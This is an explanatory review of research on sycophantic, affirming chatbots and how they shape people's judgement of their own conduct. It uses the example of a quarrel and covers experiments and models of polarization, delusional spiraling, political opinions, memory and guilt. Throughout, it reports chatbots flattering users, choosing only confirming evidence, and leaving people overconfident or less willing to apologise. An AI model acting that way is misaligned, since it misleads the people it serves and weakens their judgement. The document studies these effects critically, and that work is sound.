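In the decision experiment, the ordinary chatbot was closer to existing models than the more affirming version was. Of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, about three-quarters favoured the user's leaning less than the ordinary chatbot did, and all of them favoured it less than the more affirming version did. The finding that people moved towards the middle with the ordinary chatbot therefore applies most directly to current products.

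The affirming AI was typical of commercial products in one experiment and more extreme than any of them in the other, but these results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Cheng and colleagues counted how often a model endorsed someone's conduct, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments for and against a decision in the model's first reply. A chatbot could give Marta a balanced account of how to invest her savings and still tell her she was right to cancel on Paul.

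Lee (2026), in the Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a further experiment in which Hall and Hart asked 438 people to choose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. Hall and Hart published the results online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026.

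People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of deeper thinking. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thinking.

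This supports the view that the affirming AI in Study 3 was a realistic stand-in for ordinary chatbots in conversations about relationships. It also concerns how people react to models, which goes beyond comparing what the models write. But the outcomes Lee describes do not include blame, perceived rightness or willingness to apologise, and two equally enjoyable chatbots can still lead people to different conclusions about a quarrel. The similarity also does not show what effect either chatbot has compared with no conversation, since both could leave people's judgement of their own conduct unchanged.

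### Whether people prefer more affirmation

Whether people seem to want an affirming AI also depends on what it is compared with. Participants in the *Science* experiments preferred it to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots that both favoured the user, and found a slight preference for the less affirming one. Participants rated the more affirming chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on 5-point scales. On average, about 65 per cent wanted the same chatbot for a later task. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more affirming one, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The researchers carried out the choice for a randomly selected 1 per cent of participants, which gave people some reason to answer honestly.

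These results are compatible if people enjoy affirmation but already get about as much as they want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Companies may therefore gain little by making current chatbots more affirming, but could still disappoint many users by making them neutral.

People also differ in whether they would consult a chatbot about a moral question. Before each choice in the decision experiment, participants could say whether they would rather chat with an AI about that task or a later one. They asked for a chat less often on moral tasks than on others. Study 3 assigned everyone to a conversation, including people who would never take a quarrel to a chatbot, so its average effect may be larger or smaller than the effect on people who would.

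## How agreement can make people more extreme

Long before chatbots, social psychologists noticed that people often hold an opinion more strongly after finding that others share it. They call this polarization, and it turns mild opinions, whether for or against something, into firm ones. If judgements of one's own conduct work the same way, an affirming AI could make people surer that they were right than they would have been without it. How likely that is depends on why agreement strengthens a view.

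### Hearing that someone else agrees

Agreement may make people more extreme simply by removing doubt. Baron and colleagues tested this in four studies in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996). In one, college women's attraction ratings became more extreme after someone agreed with them and less extreme after someone contradicted them. In another, dental patients rated the comfort of a dental chair more extremely after the dentist or other patients agreed with them. People also gave more money to charity after others agreed with their views, so the effect can extend to behaviour.

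The fourth study varied how long people were exposed to what they were rating. Agreement and contradiction changed people's confidence more after a brief exposure, as one would expect if agreement fills a gap in what they know. But their attraction ratings shifted about as much after a long exposure as after a brief one. Baron and colleagues concluded from a statistical analysis that agreement raises confidence, which then makes opinions more extreme. The analysis supports that sequence but can't establish it, because confidence and extremity may rise together for some other reason.

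Marta has known about her quarrel with Paul for longer than people spend looking at a dental chair, so she might have less doubt for a chatbot to remove. But she can be certain what happened that evening and still be unsure whether it was fair.

### Hearing new arguments and repeating old ones

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up leaning further that way. This effect is called group polarization, and Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) count more than 200 studies of it in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. In one of the early studies, French students who liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them.

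Myers and Lamm reviewed this research in 1976, and two explanations have dominated since. The first is that group members pool their arguments. Each knows a few reasons for the shared view, and by the end of the discussion everyone knows most of them. The second is that people like to be slightly further than average in the direction their group favors, so they shift when they learn the average. Experiments support both explanations, since people become more extreme after hearing only others' arguments and also after learning only others' positions.

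Members of a group talk as well as listen, though, and thinking about something can by itself strengthen feelings about it. In an experiment by Sadler and Tesser, people who had time to think about a likeable or dislikeable partner developed more extreme feelings about him than people the researchers distracted. Tesser proposed that this happens because thinking brings the details into line with the overall impression. As Marta goes over the evening, she might dwell on her exhausting week and Paul's sharp message, and gradually think less about the meal he had cooked.

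Repeatedly stating a view may also make it more extreme. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, asked 150 students about political issues, raising each issue between zero and five times before a final rating on a 29-point scale. For the earlier answers, half the students chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", and the other half circled a number from 1 to 9. Final ratings became more extreme with repetition only among students who had chosen between words, though the difference between the two formats was marginally significant. The researchers had expected this pattern because people who have circled a number may remember it and stay close to it. In a second study, students who gave their views aloud in their own words also became more extreme with repetition.

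Typing to a chatbot is closer to speaking freely than to circling numbers on a rating scale. The finding also makes future experiments harder to design, because asking Marta for a rating from 1 to 7 before the chat would help show whether she changed her mind, but might make her stick to her first number.

Brauer and colleagues then separated the effects of talking and listening. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for 15 one-minute exchanges, in which each spoke for up to 30 seconds on an assigned issue. They assigned the issues so that how often students stated their view on an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it from others. After adjustment for students' starting ratings, final ratings averaged 5.81 points from the middle of the scale on discussed issues and 4.84 on the others, out of a possible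 14.

Each time students stated their own view, it moved about 0.09 points further from the middle, or roughly half a point after six repetitions. Hearing the same issue more often had no reliable effect. Hearing about it from one more person added about 0.21 points, but this result was just short of statistical significance.

Recordings from 16 of the groups suggested that repeating a view had more effect when listeners reused the speaker's arguments. The researchers tested this in a second study by telling one member of each three-person group either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid doing so. Repeating a view polarized people more when that member reused arguments. An affirming chatbot does something similar when it restates Marta's reasons in better prose, although it is only one conversation partner.

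All of these shifts were measured by ratings, which may exaggerate how much opinions changed. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considered whether people who repeat a judgement come to hold a more extreme one, or whether they become more confident and show it by choosing a number nearer the end of an ambiguous scale. Ratings of perceived rightness are ambiguous in the same way. If Marta moves from 5 to 6, she may think Paul is more to blame than she did before, or she may divide the blame as before and feel surer about it.

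### How a careful reasoner becomes sure of a mistake

These psychological explanations might suggest that polarization comes from vanity or sloppy thinking. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that it needs neither. They consider a Bayesian reasoner, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability:

new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

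Suppose a player has to discover a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. The player thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers", and the second is correct. For simplicity, say 100 sequences fit the broad rule and 10 of those also fit the narrow one.

The player suggests the narrow rule, and an affirming AI responds with a sequence that fits it, such as 8-10-12. The player assumes that the AI picked this sequence at random from all those that fit the hidden rule. On that assumption, the sequence had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if the narrow rule is true and a 1 in 100 chance if the broad one is, so the player's belief in the narrow rule rises from 50 to 91 per cent. A second such sequence raises it to 99 per cent. Both sequences obey the hidden rule and the player has calculated correctly, but the AI did not pick at random. If it had,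 the first sequence would have had a 9 in 10 chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations do not change the average belief. If many players start out 50 per cent confident in the narrow rule and half suggest each rule, everyone who suggests the narrow rule moves to 91 per cent. Of those who suggest the broad rule, a tenth happen to see a sequence that also fits the narrow one and move to 91 per cent too, while the rest drop the narrow rule altogether. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50 per cent, so individuals have become more certain without the group getting any closer to the truth.

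This result limits what the theory can explain about quarrels. An AI that only agreed with its users would strengthen whatever guilt or blamelessness they already felt, without raising average perceived rightness. The average would rise if people voiced only the view they leaned towards and most of them leaned towards thinking they were right. It would also rise if the AI defended people who said they felt guilty, as the affirming AI in Study 3 was instructed to do.

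The researchers then ran the number game with 557 people and GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, suggested a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They did this for three rounds, with the AI supplying each new sequence.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's suggestion | 8.4% | +9.5 |
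| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the player's suggestion | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Another group used an AI that was told to praise players and make them feel intelligent, but not which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which suggests that the choice of evidence does more harm than the praise.

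Confidence ended 62 points higher with the ordinary chatbot than with the random list, mostly because it fell in the random group. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about five points. The fall was appropriate, since most players were wrong. The random group also lost the most people, with 16 per cent giving no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. People also usually have little at stake in being wrong about even numbers.

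### When every fact is true

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model what happens when such conversations go on for a long time. A user starts undecided between two claims and tries to work out which is true. In each round she voices one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot has two new facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, and mentions one of them. The user then updates her belief before the next round.

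A chatbot that picks between the two facts at random will mention a misleading one 40 per cent of the time, so the user gradually learns the truth. Suppose instead that the chatbot never lies but mentions a fact that supports what the user has just said whenever it has one. It will then mention a misleading fact 64 per cent of the time when she states the false claim (1 − 0.6², the chance that at least one of the two is misleading) and 16 per cent of the time when she states the true claim (0.4², the chance that both are).

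While the user is undecided, these average 40 per cent, the same as with random choice. But once she is more than about 71 per cent convinced of the false claim, she voices it so often that most of what she hears supports it. An undecided user passes that point after hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones. After that, each conversation tends to move her further from the truth, although she can still return to it by chance.

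The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted a conversation as a spiral if the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. When the chatbot could invent facts and always appeased the user, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. Spirals were less common when the chatbot could mention only true facts, but even if such a chatbot appeased the user in just one round in ten, they were still more common than with an impartial one.

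Warning users also helped, but did not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues gave some simulated users full knowledge of how the chatbot worked and let them estimate how often it was appeasing them. These users quickly recognised a chatbot that almost always invented agreement. One that did so between 10 and 50 per cent of the time still caused more spirals than an impartial one, because its answers were informative enough to be worth believing. This is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people with opposite leanings moved closer together after using an ordinary chatbot, since users can discount flattery correctly on average while a few, by chance, end up with badly mistaken beliefs.

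In the model, even a rational user can fall into a spiral. The model can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen, because it contains no real people and its users never talk to anyone else. It also assumes that every round brings new facts. Marta's quarrel with Paul took place on one evening, and she already knows most of what happened. If she were perfectly rational, she would learn nothing from hearing the same fact again.

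### Affirming chatbots and political opinions

The closest tests of these ideas with real chatbots concern politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. PsyPost describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their view of gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

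*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The chatbot that questioned people's views made those views 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme.

Affirmed participants were about five points more extreme than challenged ones, and comparison with the control group shows that affirmation accounts for slightly more than half of that gap. If the one-point gap in perceived rightness from Study 3 divided the same way, affirmation would have raised ratings by about half a point. That is only a guess, since people have usually been arguing about gun control for years, while a quarrel may be a week old. The effects on political opinions were also small, even though the chatbot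 had instructions to affirm.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of affirmation matters. Some of the affirming and disagreeing chatbots offered facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. No group used an uninstructed chatbot. Among people whose chatbot offered facts, those whose chatbot agreed with them ended up with more extreme views than those whose chatbot disagreed. Without facts, there was no detectable difference. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but apparently did little to strengthen opinions. One-sided evidence therefore seems a better explanation for the more extreme views than agreement alone.

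Rathje and colleagues also found that affirming chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This may matter more for Marta than the effect on opinions, because empathy is close to the traits that make up moral self-image. A chatbot that agrees with her about the dinner could also raise her opinion of herself as a friend.

### An experiment in which strengthening failed

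Another experiment produced almost the reverse result. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which was told to strengthen their stated views on issues such as housing and immigration, weaken them, or talk about something other than politics. Attempts to weaken people's views made them less confident in those views, and the loss of confidence was still present up to 21 days later. Attempts to strengthen their views had no detectable effect.

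Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appear to describe the same experiment. They report three-round conversations, a drop in confidence of about 4 percentage points, and 1,293 people who took part both times. If 1,968 people started, about a third did not return, and the lasting effect is known only for those who did.

If the same were true of quarrels, the disapproving AI would account for most of the gap in Study 3, and the lasting part would come from its criticism rather than from affirmation. The follow-up can't show how long a strengthened view lasts, because the researchers had not managed to strengthen any views.

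A ceiling effect may explain the failure. People tend to be confident about the political issues that matter to them, and someone whose confidence starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points but has plenty of room to fall. However, people also tend to hold firm opinions on gun control and abortion, and certainty still rose in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues on those topics. A ceiling could therefore explain the difference only if participants in the two projects started with different levels of confidence. In Study 3, a ceiling probably didn't limit ratings much on average, since perceived rightness averaged about 5.2 out of 7 after participants used the affirming AI.

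The topic may also matter. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which voters talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Harris. Those whose chatbot backed their own candidate came to support that candidate more strongly. People may have heard fewer of the arguments for a candidate than for a familiar position on immigration. Preferring a candidate is also different from being confident in an opinion, and one can change without the other.

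The chatbots' instructions also differed. Rathje and colleagues told their chatbot to validate and affirm people, whereas the AI in the other experiment had to strengthen people's views. A chatbot trying to strengthen views may sound as if it is campaigning, and people who already agree may wonder why it is trying so hard. It may also lower their confidence by offering a weak argument for their side that they had never relied on. Nobody appears to have compared the two instructions on the same topic, so this explanation is no more certain than the others.

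### When the AI hears only one side of a quarrel

Some of these mechanisms apply more to a private quarrel than others do. The chatbot can offer Marta few of the one-sided facts that moved political opinions, because it has only her account. But it can justify her conduct by telling her that rest is a legitimate need, that a good friend would understand, or that calling someone dramatic is setting a boundary. Such arguments may be new to her, and they can change how she judges facts she already knew.

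Agreement can also raise Marta's confidence more than it should. If another dental patient finds the chair comfortable, that opinion is separate evidence because the patient has sat in it. The chatbot's judgment is based on what Marta typed, so when she treats it as a second opinion, she counts her own account twice. Batista and Griffiths describe the same mistake, except that the chatbot selects the evidence in their case and Marta selected it here.

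Repeatedly describing the quarrel is probably the mechanism that applies most directly, because Marta does this over eight rounds of messages. But she would also do it with a neutral AI or in a diary, so detecting the effect would require a comparison with people who did not describe their quarrels at all. The direction of the effect would also depend on how she felt at the start. If she already felt guilty, describing the evening several times could make her feel worse, unless the chatbot's replies eased her guilt.

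The long spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulate are the least likely to come from a single quarrel, because there are soon no new facts to add. Paul has most of the facts that Marta lacks. In the number game, people gave up wrong guesses when they saw sequences they had not expected, and a message from Paul about how he spent the evening could have a similar effect on Marta.

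## How judgements of one's own conduct are kept, revised or forgotten

After Marta closes the chatbot, her judgement of her own conduct in the quarrel could last longer than an opinion on housing policy would, because she wants to think well of herself. It could also change sooner, because Paul knows what happened and may tell her what he thinks. There is evidence for both possibilities, though much of it comes from studies involving test scores and small sums of money.

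### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can keep a belief about themselves after learning that the evidence for it was made up. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants did an unfamiliar task that involved telling things apart, and were then told that they had succeeded or failed. The researchers had assigned these results at random in advance. After they explained this to participants, the participants' impressions of their own ability largely survived. When the researchers also discussed how impressions can persist without evidence, this was generally enough to remove the false ones.

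Some of the AI's effect in Study 3 may likewise have lasted after participants learned that the researchers had assigned its stance. Marta might have even more reason than the students did to keep the judgement she had formed. A random score is worthless once people know it is random, but if a chatbot tells her that rest is a legitimate need, she can still find the argument convincing after learning that the chatbot was instructed to take her side.

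However, observers in the second experiment watched the task and overheard the explanation, and their impressions of the participants persisted too. These experiments therefore don't suggest that beliefs about oneself are unusually durable.

### Whether praise lasts longer than criticism

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people partly random feedback about how they ranked on a test in a group of ten, so two people with the same true rank could receive different feedback. Some estimated their rank immediately afterwards and others a month later. At first, positive feedback raised people's estimates and negative feedback lowered them. After a month, the effect of the positive feedback remained, but the effect of the negative feedback had faded.

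If moral verdicts follow this pattern, the gap in Study 3 would narrow over a month as people recovered from the disapproving AI's criticism. Any confidence that the affirming AI had added would remain. But the loss of confidence in the political experiment with GPT-4 lasted, which suggests that the effect of the criticism might last too. However, people may have less reason to dismiss doubts about housing policy than a low rank, which is an unflattering fact about themselves.

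By contrast, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2024) found that people given feedback on maths and verbal tests were more likely to recall it a week later if it was negative. The researchers concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well. Both findings could be right if criticism takes more than a week to fade, but the results are too mixed to show that people generally remember praise and forget criticism. Marta could also remember a chatbot's criticism and decide that it was wrong, which is harder to do with a test result.

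### Remembering oneself as more generous

Marta's judgement also depends on what she remembers doing. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,190 people in total, in which each participant divided money with five anonymous strangers. Minutes later, the researchers unexpectedly asked participants to recall how much they had given on average and paid them for accuracy. In four of the experiments, participants had also said what they considered fair.

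In the three studies where people chose freely how much to give, about a quarter to a third gave less than their own standard. These people remembered giving more than they had (*d* between 0.30 and 0.54). People who met their standard remembered accurately on average, even if the standard was low.

People who had given more than they considered fair did not remember giving less than they did. They should have made that error if people simply forget the amounts and assume that they did what they think is right.

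In the last experiment, the researchers set how much each person gave. Among participants who fell below their own standard, those who felt no responsibility for it remembered accurately, while those who felt some responsibility misremembered (*d* = 0.50). Carlson and colleagues conclude that people misremember to protect their moral self-image.

The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the misremembering. People whom the researchers made give less than their own standard still misremembered as a group (*d* = 0.28, against 0.40 for people who chose freely). The effect disappeared only when the researchers looked separately at those who felt no responsibility. They also asked about responsibility after the memory test, so people who remembered being generous may have been more willing to take credit.

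If the explanation is right, people have no reason to misremember an act they consider justified. If the chatbot convinces Marta that cancelling was fine, she can remember the dinner Paul cooked and feel no worse. Someone told by a disapproving AI that she acted badly has more to gain from misremembering what she did, perhaps by recalling that she cancelled at lunchtime. The gap between the groups could then shrink because the criticised group came to remember its conduct more favourably.

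These experiments covered minutes rather than weeks, and the anonymous strangers in them could not dispute anyone's version of events. Marta's situation differs because Paul can dispute her version, and her messages to him are still on her phone.

### Whether people forget their wrongs

In 2016 Kouchaki and Gino proposed "unethical amnesia", a tendency for memories of one's own misdeeds to become less clear over time. They describe some of their nine studies in PsyPost's *We behave a lot more badly than we remember* (2016). In one, 400 people wrote about things they had done, and they remembered their unethical acts less vividly and in less detail than their ethical ones. In another, 70 people had a chance to cheat at dice for money. A few days later, those who had cheated remembered the game less clearly than those who had not. Because the players chose whether to cheat, the cheaters may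 have differed from the honest players in other ways.

A hazy memory can still be accurate, and only one of the nine studies measured accuracy. In that study, 88 people imagined being a student who either cheated in a chemistry exam or resisted the temptation. A week later, they answered 18 true-or-false questions about the story. In *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018) repeated this study twice, then ran a version about a driver who hits a parked car and either leaves a note or drives off.

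| Study | Participants | Correct answers, ethical version | Correct answers, unethical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouchaki and Gino, exam | 88 | 15.23 | 14.37 |
| Stanley and colleagues, exam | 228 | 12.52 | 13.15 |
| Stanley and colleagues, exam again | 232 | 13.24 | 13.15 |
| Stanley and colleagues, parked car | 228 | 12.68 | 13.11 |

The original difference only just reached statistical significance. None of the three later ones did, and two of them ran in the opposite direction.

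Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested another result from the 2016 paper with 584 people, up from 258, and found no significant effect. Judging by the original sample size, this result did not come from the accuracy study and probably concerned how clear the memories felt. Some of the original data are also hard to check. In Many Co-Authors' *Memories Of Unethical Actions Become Obfuscated Over Time*, a record of who handled the data, Kouchaki reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for three of the nine studies, and that Kouchaki never had the raw data for them.

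In *Do We Really Forget Our Moral Transgressions?*, Messina, Buzzo and Berntsen (2026) used a new test of how readily people retrieve moral memories and found no evidence of unethical amnesia in five studies. Marta will therefore probably remember cancelling on Paul, even if she adjusts some of the details.

People may be more likely to forget their own misconduct when forgetting is useful to them. MindBlog (2020) reproduces the abstract of a paper on large online experiments in which people had a chance to cheat. Those who cheated forgot more when forgetting gave them an excuse to avoid responsible behaviour later, but wanting to keep a good self-image was not enough to make them forget. This second finding does not fit easily with Carlson and colleagues' explanation, because their participants had little except their self-image to protect. Marta also has an apology to avoid, so she may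 have a stronger motive to forget than they did.

### Guilt, the other person's reaction and friends

Guilt can also grow with time. Unpleasant feelings about past events usually fade, but Buzzo, Cardenas Egusquiza and Berntsen (2026), in *Guilt Endures While Anger Fades*, found an exception in two studies with at least 289 people each. People who remembered wronging someone else felt worse than they had at the time, while those who remembered being wronged felt less bad. By this pattern, Marta could come to regret the dinner while Paul is getting over it.

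This is the most direct evidence that an affirming AI's effect might wear off, but it has limits. Participants recalled events from their own lives, so they presumably rated their original feelings from memory. People looking for an example of their own wrongdoing may also choose one that still troubles them. If the chatbot has convinced Marta that she did nothing wrong, she may not think of that evening as an example.

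The seriousness of the act probably matters too. Stanley, Cabeza and colleagues found in *Memory and Counterfactual Simulations for Past Wrongdoings Foster Moral Learning and Improvement* (2021) that people report going over their past wrongs and imagining how they could have behaved better, and that they do this more with severe wrongs. Marta might therefore not think much about a cancelled dinner. If she does come to judge it more harshly, her opinion of herself need not suffer, because people who recall their immoral acts tend to feel that they have changed since (Stanley, Henne and De Brigard, 2019). She could decide next year that cancelling was selfish, but believe that she would no longer do it.

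Paul's reaction could change her mind sooner. In Guilfoyle's *The Effects of Post-Trangression Responses on Apology*, offenders were more willing to apologise when the victim directly expressed unforgiveness than when the victim directly forgave them. Indirectly expressed forgiveness also made them more willing. If Paul tells Marta plainly that he is still angry, she may be more inclined to apologise than if he tells her not to worry about it. But they have stopped answering each other, and someone who feels blameless has little reason to write first. An affirming AI could therefore delay the conversation most likely to correct Marta's judgement, which would make the AI's effect last longer.

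A friend who thinks Marta behaved badly might also make her less sure of herself by disagreeing with her, as with the attraction ratings. But she can choose whom to ask, and may prefer someone who will agree.

A friend who takes Marta's side is the closest human counterpart to an affirming AI. Guilfoyle's comparison is only indirect evidence about the effect of a friend's support, because it concerns the victim's response. It suggests that people apologise less readily when told that the matter is closed, but Paul has the standing to say so, and neither a friend nor a chatbot does. Marta may also give a friend's approval more weight if the friend knows Paul and has heard his account. Unlike the chatbot, the friend could talk to Paul and change their mind.

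### Affirming a person's values and approving of an act

Some psychologists use "affirmation" to mean reflecting on values that are important to you, an exercise that makes people apologise more fully. In two experiments published in 2014, Schumann randomly assigned people to this exercise or a control task. Participants recalled an unresolved conflict in which they had harmed someone and wrote down what they would say to that person. Independent coders looked for eight elements of an apology, including remorse and an admission of wrongdoing, and for four defences: justifying the act, blaming the victim, making excuses and playing down the harm.

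In both experiments, people who had reflected on their values offered fuller apologies and used fewer defences. In the second, the benefit was the same whether people did the reflection exercise before or after recalling the offence, and changes in mood did not explain the benefit.

In Study 3, people were less willing to make amends after talking to an affirming AI than after talking to a disapproving one. This need not conflict with Schumann's finding, because the AI affirmed people's conduct in a conflict, while her exercise affirmed their wider values. Schumann argues that admitting fault threatens people's sense that they are good, and that thinking about their wider values makes the threat easier to bear. Her participants recalled conflicts in which they had been the offender, and the exercise gave them no reason to think they hadn't been.

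A chatbot that tells Marta she had every right to cancel relieves the same discomfort by denying that she was at fault. It also gives her justifications and excuses, which people in Schumann's experiments used less after thinking about their values. Evidence that thinking about one's values improves apologies therefore doesn't show that being told one did nothing wrong is harmless.

A chatbot could support the person and criticize the act in a single reply, for example by telling Marta that she obviously cares about her friends but that leaving Paul with a cooked dinner was still unkind. Schumann's results make this approach promising, but her participants did the reflecting themselves, and praise from a chatbot may not work the same way.

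A chatbot's approval may also give people the relief they usually get from making amends, before they have made any. In *Tipping the scales*, Carpenter, Carlisle and Tsang (2014) asked 269 people about an offence they had committed and asked another 208 to imagine committing one. The imagined offences varied in whether the offender made amends and whether the victim forgave them. People forgave themselves more after making amends, partly because self-forgiveness then seemed more morally appropriate. If the chatbot tells Marta that she has nothing to feel guilty about, she may get this relief without ringing Paul.

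The same finding complicates any later comparison between groups. Someone who accepted a disapproving AI's criticism and apologised might feel as much at peace a month later as someone who never thought an apology was necessary. The two could then give the same answer to a question about guilt, although only one had taken responsibility.

### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have behaved well, or who feel that they are good, then allow themselves to behave worse. Monin and Miller found in 2001 that people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Their first choice served as a moral credential, a sign that they were not prejudiced.

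If praise from a chatbot had a licensing effect, praising Marta's character could be risky even if the chatbot never defended what she did. She might accept that she had treated Paul badly and still feel that a considerate person like her could do nothing about it. That would be roughly the opposite of what Schumann found.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a modest effect (*d* = 0.31). Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott corrected for this with two statistical methods, which lowered the estimate to 0.18 with one and −0.05 with the other.

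Replications have been more damaging to the case for moral licensing. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated randomly chosen studies online with 2.5 times as many participants and compared 25 findings with the originals. Licensing had appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings, but it appeared in only two of the replications, one of which was marginally significant. Five showed the reverse, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 18 showed no reliable effect. Many of the original studies had been too small. The median study had a 59 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and an 11 per cent chance of detecting one as large as the replication found.

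Donnelly and colleagues could repeat only studies that worked online, and moral licensing may depend on having an audience. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when someone was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. People may therefore use good deeds mainly to protect their reputation with others.

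Marta talks to the chatbot alone, so on these figures licensing should have almost no effect on her. Licensing might matter more if she showed the chatbot's praise to mutual friends. The effect is too uncertain to explain the lower repair intention after the affirming AI in Study 3. That result also doesn't require licensing, because people who don't think they did anything wrong don't need moral credit to skip an apology.

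## How persuasion effects fade, and when fading effects still add up

We can learn little from research on guilt and memory about how quickly Marta's judgement might change. Persuasion researchers have measured this more directly, mostly with political opinions, by changing people's views and asking about them again later. Some of the changes disappeared within a week, while others lasted at least three months.

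### Half-life and retention

If an effect shrinks at a constant rate, its size after *t* days is

E(t) = E0 × 0.5^(t/h)

where E0 is the immediate effect and *h* is the half-life in days. Suppose an affirming AI creates a gap of one point in perceived rightness, with a half-life of 7 days. The gap is 0.5 points after one week, 0.25 after two and about 0.05 after 30 days, so retention at 30 days is 5 per cent. The calculation also works in reverse. A researcher who finds a quarter of an effect left after 14 days can infer a half-life of 7 days, provided the rate really is constant.

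Retention divides the later average effect by the immediate one, so it may not show whether individuals' changes lasted. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, imagines a treatment that changes half the participants immediately but only briefly, and the other half only later. The average effect is the same on both dates, so retention is 100 per cent, even though none of the immediate changes lasted. Retention is also hard to estimate when the immediate effect is small, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies errors. For one of his experiments, Coppock estimated retention at 99 per cent, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 114 percentage points.

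Many researchers have asked only whether the later effect is statistically significant, which can mislead even more. In a study by Druckman and Nelson that Coppock describes, a news story raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, but only about half the participants had come back. The later estimate was not reliably different from either zero or 0.71, so it was consistent with the effect having vanished or having lasted in full.

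### Effects that level off

An effect may also fade towards a floor above zero:

E(t) = F + (E0 − F) × 0.5^(t/h)

Here *F* is the part that stays, and *h* is the half-life of the rest. Coppock found this pattern with newspaper opinion pieces. Five groups each read a piece on a different policy, such as a flat tax or the railway company Amtrak, and a sixth group read none. Everyone answered questions on all five policies immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. At day 10, 52 per cent of the immediate effect remained, and at day 30, 50 per cent did. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found shifts of about half a point on a 7-point scale.

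The first two measurements were not enough to predict the third. The table shows three curves that all pass through 100 per cent on the first day and 52 per cent on day 10.

| Share of the effect that never fades | Half-life of the rest | Retention at day 10 | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 days | 52% | 14% |
| 25% | 6.8 days | 52% | 29% |
| 50% | 2.2 days | 52% | 50% |

Two measurements can't determine three unknowns (the immediate effect, the floor and the half-life). If someone measured Marta's group on the first evening and again ten days later, a result of 52 per cent could mean that the effect was still fading towards zero or that it had already stopped fading.

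Coppock's tentative explanation for the floor is that people give a new argument too much weight when they first hear it. They later give it less weight, but it stays in their minds. On the evening of the dinner, the idea that rest is a legitimate need might seem decisive to Marta. By the following week it might be one consideration among several, and it might remain one for a long time.

### From television adverts to conversations on the doorstep

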